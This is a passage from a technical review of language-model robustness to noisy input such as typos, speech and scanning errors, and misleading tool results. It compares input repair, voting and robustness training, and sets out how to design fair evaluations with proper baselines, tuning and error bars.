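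BEA-19 scoring credits only edits that exactly match the reference. Three annotators who compared GPT-4's corrections with human ones preferred GPT-4's 73% of the time on JFLEG and 68% on BEA-19. But a more fluent correction isn't necessarily closer to what the writer meant. GPT-4 turned "i have studed for just examination wayse studed" into "I have studied just for the sake of examinations", which may or may not be the intended meaning.

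Singh and colleagues also argue that models are robust on the grounds that their vectors for clean and damaged text are similar. An OpenAI embedding model gave cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.98 on BEA-19. This is weak evidence, because some of the changes replaced words with their antonyms. A model that gives nearly the same vector to sentences with opposite meanings may be insensitive to the difference.

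Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, got less encouraging results with open models. They added simulated speech-recognition, scanning, grammar and typing errors to 1,000 MMLU exam questions. To imitate speech errors, they ran recordings through a speech recogniser and trained small models to reproduce its mistakes. Despite the paper's title, these questions are samples rather than instructions.

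One of three models repaired each question before Mistral 7B answered it. The table gives Mistral's accuracy for each type of noise, averaged over four levels of severity.

| Noise | No repair | Repair by ChatGPT-3.5 | Repair by Mistral 7B itself | Repair by Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 50.8% | 46.6% | 45.1% |
| Speech recognition | 46.1% | 49.0% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Scanning | 45.8% | 48.4% | 47.2% | 44.7% |
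| Grammar | 48.0% | 49.9% | 48.4% | 44.4% |
| Typing | 45.6% | 49.6% | 47.2% | 44.2% |

ChatGPT-3.5 recovered about 82% of the accuracy lost to typing errors, 67% of the loss from speech errors and 57% of the loss from scanning errors. The scanning result doesn't fit the evidence explanation very well, because scanning errors also leave most letters intact. The differences between these percentages may be partly due to chance, since the losses were under 5 points.

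Correcting its own input raised Mistral's accuracy by an average of 1.2 points on noisy questions but lowered it by 3.8 points on clean ones. On these figures, self-correction would raise overall accuracy only if more than three quarters of the questions were noisy. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 check 500 real user messages, and it found noise in just over 40% of them. If 40% of questions were noisy, correcting every question would lower Mistral's overall accuracy by about 1.8 points.

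Llama 2's corrections lowered average accuracy on every type of noise, partly because they deleted important content. One question asked how a firm's move from the United States to Brazil would affect the two countries' gross domestic product. Llama 2 kept the statement that the firm had moved but deleted the question. A length check like the one in NTRL-Code could catch such deletions.

The poor results may be partly because these repairers, unlike those in Agrawal and colleagues' study, had no worked examples. Model size probably matters too. Wang and colleagues tried training a 1.1-billion-parameter model to repair questions, but it had trouble identifying what the user wanted.

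All three repairers are now old, but a newer and much larger one doesn't guarantee success. In the 2026 programming study by Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, repair by a 480-billion-parameter model did more harm than good on average.

### Repairs that change the right answer

Even a perfect repairer lowers accuracy when the task depends on the errors it removes. In a grammar-judgement task such as CoLA, the correct label for "The boys is here" is "unacceptable". A repairer would change the sentence to "The boys are here", and the model would then call it acceptable, which is wrong for the original sentence. If 30 out of 100 sentences were ungrammatical, a perfect repairer followed by a perfect model would get all 30 wrong and score 70%.

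Repairing only the instruction avoids this problem. The system can change "Judje whether this sentence is grammatical" to "Judge whether this sentence is grammatical" and leave the sample unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues' good results on CoLA came from repairing instructions, so they don't show that repairing the samples is safe.

If the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, correcting "The boys is here" changes the answer, so the mistake is not a perturbation. In a film review, the same mistake would be harmless noise. A repairer that receives only the sample, without the task, can't distinguish these cases.

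A model can over-correct even when it is explicitly told not to. Singh and colleagues told GPT-4 to make conservative corrections and keep the original words as far as possible. One sentence contained "frigo" (French for "fridge") and "amianto" (Italian for "asbestos"), and GPT-4 translated both into English. This would help many readers, but it would make the sample useless if the task were to find foreign words.

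The next table shows the same problem in names, code, dialect and deliberate misspelling. The examples are invented, and experiments are needed to find out how often models would make such repairs.

| Original sample | Possible repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the record for Jhon Smyth | Find the record for John Smith | The system retrieves another person's record |
| Why does "pritn(total)" fail? | Why does "print(total)" fail? | The mistake the user asked about is gone |
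| I'm after taking my tablets | I'll take my tablets after | A dose already taken seems to be still to come |
| Your Paypa1 account is locked | Your PayPal account is locked | A fraud filter loses a sign that the message is fake |

Names are risky because a repairer tends to prefer common words. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 restored "oJn amRh" to "Jon Rahm", but Rahm is a famous golfer and the sentence was about his victory in a major tournament. An unknown person with an unusual name would be easier to confuse with someone else.

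In code, even a real misspelling may be best left alone. A program with a variable called "recieved" works as long as the spelling is the same everywhere, and correcting it in only one place can break the program.

The dialect example contains no error. In Irish English, "I'm after taking my tablets" means the speaker has just taken them. A repairer that treats standard English as the only correct form could change the sentence to mean that the speaker has yet to take them, and the patient might then receive advice to take a second dose.

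A list of protected words is much less useful for samples than for instructions. A developer can list the class labels in advance, but not every name, variable or dialect expression that users might write.

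## Whether stronger models still need these methods

Repair, voting and robustness training all require extra computation, and a repairer can also damage text that was fine. An operator would have little reason to use these methods if capable models already handled noisy text about as well as clean text. One view is that larger models and built-in reasoning are removing the problem, and that crude scoring created much of it. The opposing view is that typing errors still make even strong models less accurate, and that reasoning doesn't restore the lost accuracy. Evaluations published in 2026 give each view some support.

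### Losses shrink with scale

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests two commercial models and six open ones on altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. The changes include typos, extra spaces, deleted stop words, paraphrases by GPT-4o, and padding, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the changes most likely to alter meaning and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer.

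The table gives average accuracy without worked examples.

| Model | Clean | Typos | PDR, typos | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 0.214 | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 0.109 | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 0.113 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 0.122 | 68.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 0.108 | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 0.092 | 76.9% |
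| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 0.126 | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 0.054 | 76.8% |

Within each family, larger models lose a smaller share of their accuracy to typos, but the loss shrinks slowly with size. Qwen3 32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3 4B, yet its PDR is still three quarters as high. Padding the input with quotation marks, by contrast, halves the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B but lowers that of the two commercial models by less than 2 points. Seleznyov and colleagues found a similar contrast between small models and GPT-4.1 when they varied the format of prompts, so stronger models do seem less sensitive to layout.

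Most operators should expect smaller typo losses than these, because the default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo. In the patient messages that Gourabathina and colleagues tested, only about one word in seven would be damaged.

GPT-5's result needs particular caution. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and describe its scores as a lower bound on its performance under noise. It also lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding, including paraphrases and extra spaces around punctuation. Claude lost at most 0.4 points under those two changes. A loss that uniform may come from a difference between the runs, in which case the typos themselves lowered GPT-5's score by closer to 5 points than 9.

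Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used lighter noise, with one wrong character in each of 10% of the words. When the typos came from pressing a neighbouring key, Llama 3.1 8B lost 11 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 18 points on GSM8K. In a smaller test, Llama 3.3 70B lost about 1 point on each. Swapping adjacent letters did more harm, and even the 70B model lost 13 points on GSM8K.

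Training can close much of the remaining gap. In the CoIPO experiments, Qwen2.5 72B lost 4.7 points on noisy prompts, so scale alone had not removed the problem. Plain fine-tuning on noisy prompts cut that loss to 0.2 points.

### Clean accuracy is a poor guide

Among small models, neither size nor accuracy on clean text reliably predicts robustness. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on sorting 500 voice assistant requests into 60 categories. For the noise results, they focus on the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean text.

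Typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 11.7 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, even though Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy of all on clean input. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average. Lowercasing did not change any model's accuracy, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case.

Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for input with many typos. It scores 61.1% on such input, against 60.1% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but on clean input it scores 62.4%, against 71.8%. On these figures, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, though less robust, would give more correct answers overall unless over 90% of requests were as noisy as those in the test. The results also come from a single random set of typos, and the researchers support their claim that clean accuracy doesn't predict robustness with a few striking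 examples rather than a correlation.

In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) also found no clear link between size and robustness to typos among open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They suspect that training data matters more. Two models from Microsoft's Phi family were among the most fragile, perhaps because their training relied heavily on synthetic text, which contains few typing errors.

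Noise can also change which model looks best. In Brittlebench, a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. But that figure counts any swap, including one between the two 70B Llama models, whose clean scores differ by less than 2 points.

### Losses that come from scoring

A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong because its format is unexpected. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the earlier evidence overstates models' sensitivity to the prompt because it relies on this kind of rigid answer matching.

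Brittlebench contains a likely example. Its scoring program accepts only an option letter inside a particular pair of tags. With quotation marks around the text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9%, and 10.7% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model must often have failed to give an answer the program could read. A more tolerant program might have recovered some of the lost points.

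The test of 41 models has a similar weakness, because it allowed only 20 tokens of output and required an exact match. The small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored zero on clean requests because it used up all 20 tokens before reaching an answer. A larger model from the same series lost 25.9 points, half its clean accuracy, when requests contained typos. If the typos made it reason for longer, some of that loss would come from the token limit.

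The boundary is less clear in programming tasks. When Romanou and colleagues split words in HumanEval problems, models copied the stray spaces into their code and wrote lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The intended logic was right, so the model had understood the problem, but a user would rightly count the program as a failure because it wouldn't run.

Scoring can't easily explain the whole loss, because losses vary widely by type of noise even with the same scoring program. Claude lost 4.3 points with typos and at most 0.4 with paraphrases. In the tests by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, swapped letters cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.5% to 56.9%, whereas fillers such as "um" and "you know" left it at 84.0%. If rigid matching were the main cause, paraphrases and fillers should have lowered accuracy more than they did.

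### Brittleness as a share of variance

Like Sadrieh, Romanou and colleagues measure how much a model's score on the same question varies between versions, but they report it as a share of all the variation in its results. To do so, they split the total variance into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, across all questions and all versions of each question. Then

variance of Y = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

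The first part reflects differences in difficulty between questions. The second reflects changes in the answers when only the wording or spelling changes. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers two questions, each written in four versions. It gets the first right every time and the second right twice. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is between the questions and 0.125 is within them, so the brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or 67%.

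Perturbations account for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than 25% in the commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, the share is over half. These figures are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, so they also include ordinary variation between runs.

A high share can also accompany a small loss. If a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly in every version and gets the last one right half the time, its brittleness score is 50%, but noise can make it miss at most one question in a hundred. The score describes what kind of errors remain, and it can rise because the model now answers nearly all other questions correctly.

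### Broken words and diverted attention

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also argue that typos do so much more harm than fillers because the unfamiliar fragments of a misspelt word affect attention. Attention sets how much each earlier token contributes to the vector at the current position. These contributions are shares of a fixed total, so a fragment that takes a larger share leaves less for the rest of the text. In one GSM8K problem, typos increased the length from 48 tokens to 63, the fragments took 67% of the attention, and the model answered 4 instead of 14.

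Across 4,160 cases that four open models had answered correctly on clean text, an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation went with nearly double the odds of a wrong answer. Longer prompts don't explain this, since fillers add tokens but do little harm.

A more direct test is less convincing. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2% with harmless padding words and 64.2% with wrong-key typos that added the same number of tokens. Swapped letters caused as much fragmentation as wrong keys, but the model scored 68.2% with them, close to its clean score of 69.4%. In the main results, it scored only 51.8% with wrong keys and 42.0% with swapped letters at the same noise rate, so something else must differ between the two experiments.

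The model seems to need to attend to the fragments to work out the original word, so the extra attention may be partly a response to the damage rather than a separate cause of failure. Reducing attention to the fragments lowered accuracy, by as much as 31 points on GSM8K. Giving the model the attention pattern from the clean text while leaving the damaged tokens in place also lowered accuracy in three of four models. Restoring both the tokens and the attention pattern recovered 45 to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

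More fragmentation does not always lower accuracy more. In a test of Llama 3.3 70B, scanner-style errors broke up more words than any other noise, yet the model's GSM8K score stayed at 91% or above, compared with 95% on clean text. Swapped letters broke up fewer words but lowered the score to 79%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that scanner errors leave fragments the model has often seen before.

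The content that a typo damages seems to matter more. When the swapped letters were in a number in a GSM8K problem, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when they were elsewhere. In problems with an added irrelevant sentence, damaging the relevant text lowered the score by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 for damaging the irrelevant sentence, although the fragments drew attention in both cases.

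Part of the measured loss comes from noise that changes numbers, not from a lack of robustness. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the problem is still readable but has a different answer. Neither a larger model nor more reasoning could recover the original number unless it appears elsewhere in the text. Brittlebench avoids this by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions.

### Reasoning and typing errors

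A model that reasons before answering has a chance to notice a misspelling and work out the intended word. To test whether this helps, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and with reasoning effort set to high. They used 100 questions from each of four datasets, including PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. Each table cell gives accuracy on clean text, on text with wrong-key typos, and on text with swapped letters.

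| Dataset | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 / 77 / 87 | 89 / 70 / 86 |
| PIQA | 95 / 79 / 88 | 91 / 83 / 90 |
| HellaSwag | 83 / 77 / 86 | 86 / 63 / 78 |
| GSM8K | 97 / 93 / 82 | 96 / 87 / 73 |
| Average | 90.8 / 81.5 / 85.8 | 90.5 / 75.8 / 81.8 |

Wrong-key typos lowered scores by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, perhaps by carrying an early misreading through more steps. The evidence for amplification is weak. The two average scores under wrong-key noise differ by 5.7 points, about two standard errors if the runs are independent, and the pattern reverses on PIQA. The GSM8K results under swapped letters probably also include problems whose numbers were damaged. The results better support the weaker claim that switching on reasoning didn't remove the problem.

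A larger drop in accuracy can also accompany higher accuracy on noisy text. When GPT-4o was asked to reason step by step, swapping letters in GSM8K problems lowered its accuracy by 20 points, from 90% to 70%. When it answered directly, the drop was 2 points, from 42% to 40%. For GPT-5.4, however, reasoning lowered average accuracy on noisy text without raising it on clean text.

Romanou and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces. Reasoning made Claude more accurate in general, fixing wrong answers 2.4 times as often as it introduced new errors. It made Claude only slightly more robust, reducing the average loss from noise from 2.79 points to 2.38. In the main results, the same three changes lowered Claude's score by 5.1 points on average, so the size of the loss depends on the setup even for one model.

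### Reasoning and misleading content

Misleading content, such as a contradictory request or a false search result, poses a different problem from typos, which obscure the intended word. The content is legible, but the model has to determine whether it is reliable.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of noise in agents, which are models that carry out a task over several steps using tools such as a search engine. It tested them in conversations with users and on search questions. The user noise includes vague, contradictory and irrelevant instructions. The tool noise includes failed calls, missing data and false information. A language model wrote the noise, following instructions tuned so that the noise would harm a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable.

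Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, and tool noise did more damage than user noise. Contradictory instructions were the most harmful kind of user noise, and failed tool calls the most harmful kind of tool noise. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can often use general knowledge to work out what a confused user means, but not to replace a missing or false tool result.

They report that reasoning models, which they call thinking models, were less robust than other models in most scenarios. They conclude from the models' records that these models often treat the noise as an important clue and build an elaborate argument around it. They blame training data from which developers have removed nearly all noise.

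The paper's own accuracy figures are more mixed. They include eight models in versions with and without reasoning, each tested under five combinations of task and noise. The reasoning version lost a smaller share of its accuracy in 24 of these 40 comparisons. Under noise, it was more accurate in 28 and less accurate in five. For example, with tool noise on one conversation benchmark, Qwen3-Max fell from 57% to 34% without reasoning and from 87% to 56% with it.

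The disagreement may arise because comparing all reasoning models with all the others mixes the effect of reasoning with differences between model families. The choice of noise may also have put reasoning models at a disadvantage, because the paper's example of a reference agent is o3, itself a reasoning model. The matched pairs suggest that reasoning usually helps with misleading content, but not nearly enough to make an agent reliable.

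### Methods still untested on the strongest models

Evidence that noise still harms strong models doesn't show that repair, voting or training would help them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested several kinds of repair, but only with open models. On GSM8K, when Llama 3.1 8B repaired its own input, it recovered half the accuracy it had lost to wrong-key typos and none of what it had lost to swapped letters. On BoolQ, repair cut its accuracy from 73% to 13% because it rewrote the passages that the questions were about. Guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so most of the outputs were probably unusable.

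A stronger repairer, Llama 3.3 70B, avoided that collapse but otherwise helped little. It recovered all the accuracy lost to wrong keys on BoolQ, but none of the accuracy lost to swapped letters on BoolQ or to either kind of noise on GSM8K. Each test had 100 questions, and the BoolQ losses amounted to only a few questions, so the exact percentages there mean little. The GSM8K losses were about 20 points, so the failure to recover them is harder to dismiss.

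None of these evaluations tested repair, voting or robustness training on GPT-5.4, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Seleznyov and colleagues found that voting over formats made GPT-4.1 more consistent, but their prompts contained no typing errors. A frontier model might repair a passage much more carefully than Llama 3.1 8B, or it might gain nothing from repair because it already reads most misspellings correctly. The newest commercial model in the five evaluations is GPT-5.4, so none of them covers models released since summer 2026.

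## How to design a fair comparison

Only new experiments can show whether repair, voting or training helps the strongest models. Their rankings can change with any one of several choices that have little to do with the methods, such as how to average the scores, which noise to use and how much tuning to do.

### How to average

Agrawal and colleagues rank methods by how much they reduce average PDR. Word substitution harmed performance more than character edits did, so it has more influence on the ranking.

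Calculating the reduction for each attack separately and then averaging the two would be just as reasonable. Single-pass repair removes 25.3% of the damage from word substitution and 79.2% of the damage from character edits, so its average would be 52.3% instead of 41.7%. Ensembling would also overtake representation alignment.

In the table, only the reductions in average PDR come directly from the paper. The other figures are calculated from its rounded averages, so they are approximate. Estimated accuracy is a method's clean accuracy multiplied by 1 minus its average PDR. The last column assumes that one instruction in five is damaged and the rest are clean.

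| Method | Reduction in average PDR | Average of the two reductions | Estimated accuracy, all damaged | Estimated accuracy, one in five damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 70.0% | 78.1% |
| Representation alignment | 33.8% | 33.1% | 73.2% | 78.5% |
| Ensembling | 33.3% | 38.6% | 73.3% | 78.7% |
| Self-denoising, single pass | 41.7% | 52.3% | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| Self-denoising, iterative | 44.3% | 54.3% | 74.4% | 78.9% |
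| Supervised denoising, iterative | 59.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 78.3% |

Neither average suits every purpose. Averaging the reductions gives too much weight to attacks that do almost no damage, since lowering a PDR from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as a 50% reduction. An operator should weight each kind of noise by how often it occurs. On these figures, untrained iterative repair is more accurate than the trained version when character edits make up more than about 62% of the damaged instructions.

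The percentage reductions also make the methods look further apart than they are. They range from 33% to 59%, but the estimated accuracies of the five defences are within two points of one another. When only one instruction in five is damaged, supervised denoising falls from first place to fifth, because it is about a point less accurate on clean instructions than the untrained repairers. The five defences are then within 0.6 points of one another, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For a fair comparison, researchers need to choose the mix of noise and the noise rate before they see any results.

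### Small drops and low accuracy

The method with the smallest drop in accuracy can also be the least accurate. In the Llama results of Yang and colleagues, noise lowered accuracy by 3.20 points with plain fine-tuning and by 3.88 with CoIPO. PDR was also slightly lower for plain fine-tuning, at 0.056 against 0.058. An operator choosing between the two models would still want CoIPO, because its average accuracy was 63.90%, compared with 54.72% for plain fine-tuning.

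The drop in accuracy from clean to noisy text measures how much noise harms a particular system. To choose between systems, an operator needs their accuracy on both noisy and clean text, with every defence switched on in both cases. If researchers publish both figures for each kind of noise, readers can decide how much weight to give each figure.

Yang and colleagues also propose a measure, the decoding radius, that takes starting accuracy into account. It is the largest number of character edits at which accuracy stays at or above a chosen level. If the operator needs 80% accuracy, a system that gets 75% on clean text fails, however little accuracy it loses to noise.

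When a comparison uses several templates, the right measure depends on who will use the result. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out that developers of a general-purpose model may care about performance across many wordings, whereas developers of a single product can search for a good wording and keep it. On LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, models based on Llama did about as well as models based on T5 when each had its best instruction, but the Llama models did worse on average because many instructions suited them badly.

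Developers must choose the best instruction template on different data from the data they use for the final score. Suppose 200 templates all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on its own random 100 samples. The highest-scoring template would reach about 83% by chance, but its accuracy in use would still be about 70%.

### Counting the cost

Agrawal and colleagues' methods differ much more in the number of model calls they need than in accuracy. The table counts the calls for 1,000 samples, first when the one instruction is damaged and the samples are clean, and then when the instruction is clean and every sample contains a noisy message.

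| Method | One damaged instruction | 1,000 noisy messages |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, or a model trained to resist noise | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Single-pass repair | 1,001 | 2,000 |
| Iterative repair, at most five passes | up to 1,005 | up to 6,000 |
| Five repairs and a vote | 5,005 | 10,000 |

Single-pass repair adds one call in total when the instruction is damaged, but doubles the number of calls when every message is noisy. Five-way ensembling takes five times as much compute as single-pass repair in both cases. A fair test would let single-pass repair use the same amount of compute, for instance on a larger repairer.

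The number of model calls is only a rough measure of computation, because a model has to write about 300 words to repair a 300-word message but can classify it with one word. Researchers should also count tokens. They should measure how long the user waits as well, because an ensemble can produce its five answers at the same time, while iterative repair has to finish each pass before starting the next.

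Training also takes computation, before the first message arrives. Sadrieh reports that one training run with varied templates took six to ten hours and that the 8-billion-parameter models needed four H100 processors, or up to 40 processor-hours in total. If repairing one message takes two seconds on one such processor, a model that took 40 processor-hours to train and needs no repair saves computation only after 72,000 messages. Tuning and retraining raise that number.

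### Simple baselines

In other areas of machine learning, elaborate methods have seemed better than a simple alternative until researchers implemented and tuned the simple one carefully. This happened in domain generalisation, where a model learns from several sources of data and must then work on a source it has never seen. For example, a model trained on photographs and sketches might have to recognise objects in paintings.

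Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine baseline algorithms. Earlier papers had used different data, models and rules for choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare. Plain training, which minimises the average error on the training data, matched the best results on all seven datasets.

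*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) gives a possible reason. Many specialised methods add a penalty to the ordinary loss, and the paper suggests that minimising the two together can leave the model with more errors on its training data. That would hurt its performance on both seen and unseen sources. A consistency penalty for noisy prompts could have the same effect. Researchers can check by reporting the ordinary loss with and without the penalty.

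The second precedent comes from training one model on several tasks at once. The tasks' gradients often conflict, so researchers have designed special optimisers to reconcile them. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding up the task losses worked as well as these optimisers or better, when combined with the usual regularisation and stabilisation techniques. The paper suggests that many of the special optimisers work partly as regularisation.

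*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from large experiments on language and images. The special optimisers did no better than ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses.

Sadrieh and Štefánik's controlled test of PPCL and CoIN fits the same pattern, since plain training on varied templates usually did as well. CoIPO or any other new method might keep its lead over the obvious baselines, but we can't know that from a paper that leaves them out.

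The baselines should match the claim. A new repairer has to beat a spell checker and a single pass by the answering model, and an ensemble has to beat its best member. A training method has to beat the same model fine-tuned on the noisy examples, and also on clean versions of those examples for the same number of steps. Papers that present training as an alternative to repair should also test repair.

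### Equal tuning

Giving every method the same settings doesn't tune them equally. Agrawal and colleagues took the shared settings for their two trained methods from an earlier study because they had worked well on many tasks. The settings may still suit one method better than the other.

In Sadrieh's searches, the best learning rate for the same model differed between methods by up to a factor of five. For Qwen3 8B, it was 0.00001 with plain training and 0.00005 with CoIN. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.00005 with plain training, 0.00009 with CoIN and 0.0001 with PPCL. A shared rate would have put at least one method at a disadvantage on each model.

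Tuning a prompt counts as tuning a method's settings. Agrawal and colleagues tuned the worked examples in their repair prompt but don't describe a similar search for the best layer to align, which may have given repair a small advantage.

Researchers should give each method the same number of trials, say 20, which its developers can use to tune learning rates, penalty weights or the wording of the repair prompt. The researchers should then score the chosen version once on new data. Otherwise, whoever tries the most settings benefits from luck, as does a developer who picks the best of 200 templates.

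### Unfamiliar noise and unfamiliar tasks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for handling unseen data is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. If researchers choose the settings by checking scores on that data, it is no longer unseen. Similarly, a method tuned on the typing errors used in the test is partly fitted to them, even if the model never trained on them.

With four kinds of noise, researchers can train and tune on three and test on the fourth, then repeat until each kind has been left out once. This takes four training runs instead of one, but it shows whether a method works on noise it wasn't trained on. Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues could show this, because both groups trained on every kind of noise they tested. The worked examples in a repair prompt should also leave out the kind of noise being tested, since a model can learn the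 style of an attack from them.

The test tasks should also be new, and using separate datasets doesn't guarantee this. Sadrieh found templates that turned the sentence-completion items of HellaSwag, a test dataset, into topic classification, which was one of the training tasks. He removed these, along with templates that no model could reasonably answer. One example was "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", for which the expected answer was "other location". Leaving unanswerable templates in would lower every method's worst-template score and make all models look more sensitive to wording than they are.

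Researchers who use a search to find damaging perturbations should rerun it on each complete system, including its defence, because the most damaging change to an undefended model may be harmless to a defended one.

### Noise from real users

Synthetic noise is convenient for training, but the final test should include messages as people sent them. Two editors can independently write down what each sender meant, without seeing any model's output. If they disagree about a message, it is ambiguous, and the researchers should report it separately rather than count it against a method. Every system then answers both the original message and the edited version.

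The test set should include clean messages in their natural proportion, so that a repairer loses points for changing text that needed no repair. A test set containing only damaged messages doesn't penalize those changes.

Real messages often contain several kinds of noise at once. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions. Some pairs lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did. The order of the two changes also affected the result. A method that handles typos alone and stray spaces alone may fail when a message has both.

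Noise written by a language model may be too easy a test. Romanou and colleagues suggest this as one reason GPT-4o's paraphrases did so little harm in their tests. GPT-4o may have put the questions into more standard language, or into wording that is easier for language models. Paraphrases written by people would avoid this problem.

People also need to check that synthetic changes leave the correct answer unchanged. Romanou and colleagues did this for the changes most likely to alter the meaning. They had three experts label 35 samples for every combination of benchmark and change, then compared the experts' judgements with a model's. This check takes a modest amount of work and helps avoid counting a wrong answer as a failure of robustness when the change has made the question impossible to answer.

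### Reading the answers

A scoring program that accepts only exact labels can reverse a ranking. Suppose an untrained model with repair classifies 800 of 1,000 noisy reviews correctly, but in 50 of those cases it writes "favourable" where the program accepts only "positive". A fine-tuned model gets 780 right and always uses the accepted wording. The program gives the untrained model 75% and the fine-tuned model 78%, although the untrained model classified more reviews correctly.

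Researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted labels instead of reading its text. Sadrieh warns that this can hide sensitivity to wording, because the right label can stay slightly more probable than the others even when the text the model would write changes. Deployed models usually write their answers without choosing from a list, so he treats written answers as the main measure and label probabilities as a check.

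Researchers should settle the scoring rules before the test and report answers the scoring program can't read separately from wrong ones. They can then give a person 100 of these unreadable answers from each system, without saying which system wrote them, and count how many were right. If a method's whole advantage is that more of its answers are readable, a better output format might achieve the same thing without the method.

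### Testing the differences

A test score is an estimate, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty. For n independent questions and accuracy p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 75% on 1,000 samples has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 1.9 points if the scores are treated as independent, so a lead of 1.5 points would be weak evidence that one method is better.

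However, both methods usually answer the same questions, so Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Suppose repair is right and training wrong on 40 of the 1,000 samples, and the reverse is true on 25. Repair leads by 1.5 points. Since the methods are both right or both wrong on the other 935 samples, the standard error of the lead is √65/1,000, or 0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 3.1 points, which is much narrower than before but still includes zero.

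Researchers can use the same reasoning to plan the size of a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of δ, when the methods disagree on a share d of the samples, they need about

n = 7.84 × d/δ²

With disagreement on 6.5% of samples, as in the example, detecting a one-point lead takes about 5,100 samples. A two-point lead takes about 1,300.

These formulas assume that the samples are independent, which isn't true of samples that share a damaged instruction. Miller found a similar problem in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, but allowing for shared passages raised it to 1.34.

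Even a weak correlation between answers matters when many samples share an instruction. Suppose six instructions with 1,000 samples each give 6,000 answers, and answers under the same instruction have a correlation of 0.01. By the formula for the effective number of voters in an ensemble, the 6,000 answers carry about as much information as 546 independent ones.

Adding samples per instruction does little to reduce the error that comes from testing only a few instructions. If one method's lead over another varies between instructions with a standard deviation of 4 points, six instructions leave a standard error of at least 1.6 points, however many samples each one has. Reducing it to 0.5 points takes at least 64 instructions. Agrawal and colleagues used six per task and reported no standard errors, so the ranking of methods with similar scores is uncertain.

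It is therefore better to use many instructions with fewer samples each. Mizrahi and colleagues used about 200 paraphrased instructions per task, with 100 samples for each. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%, so a comparison that used only one of these words would have favoured one of the models.

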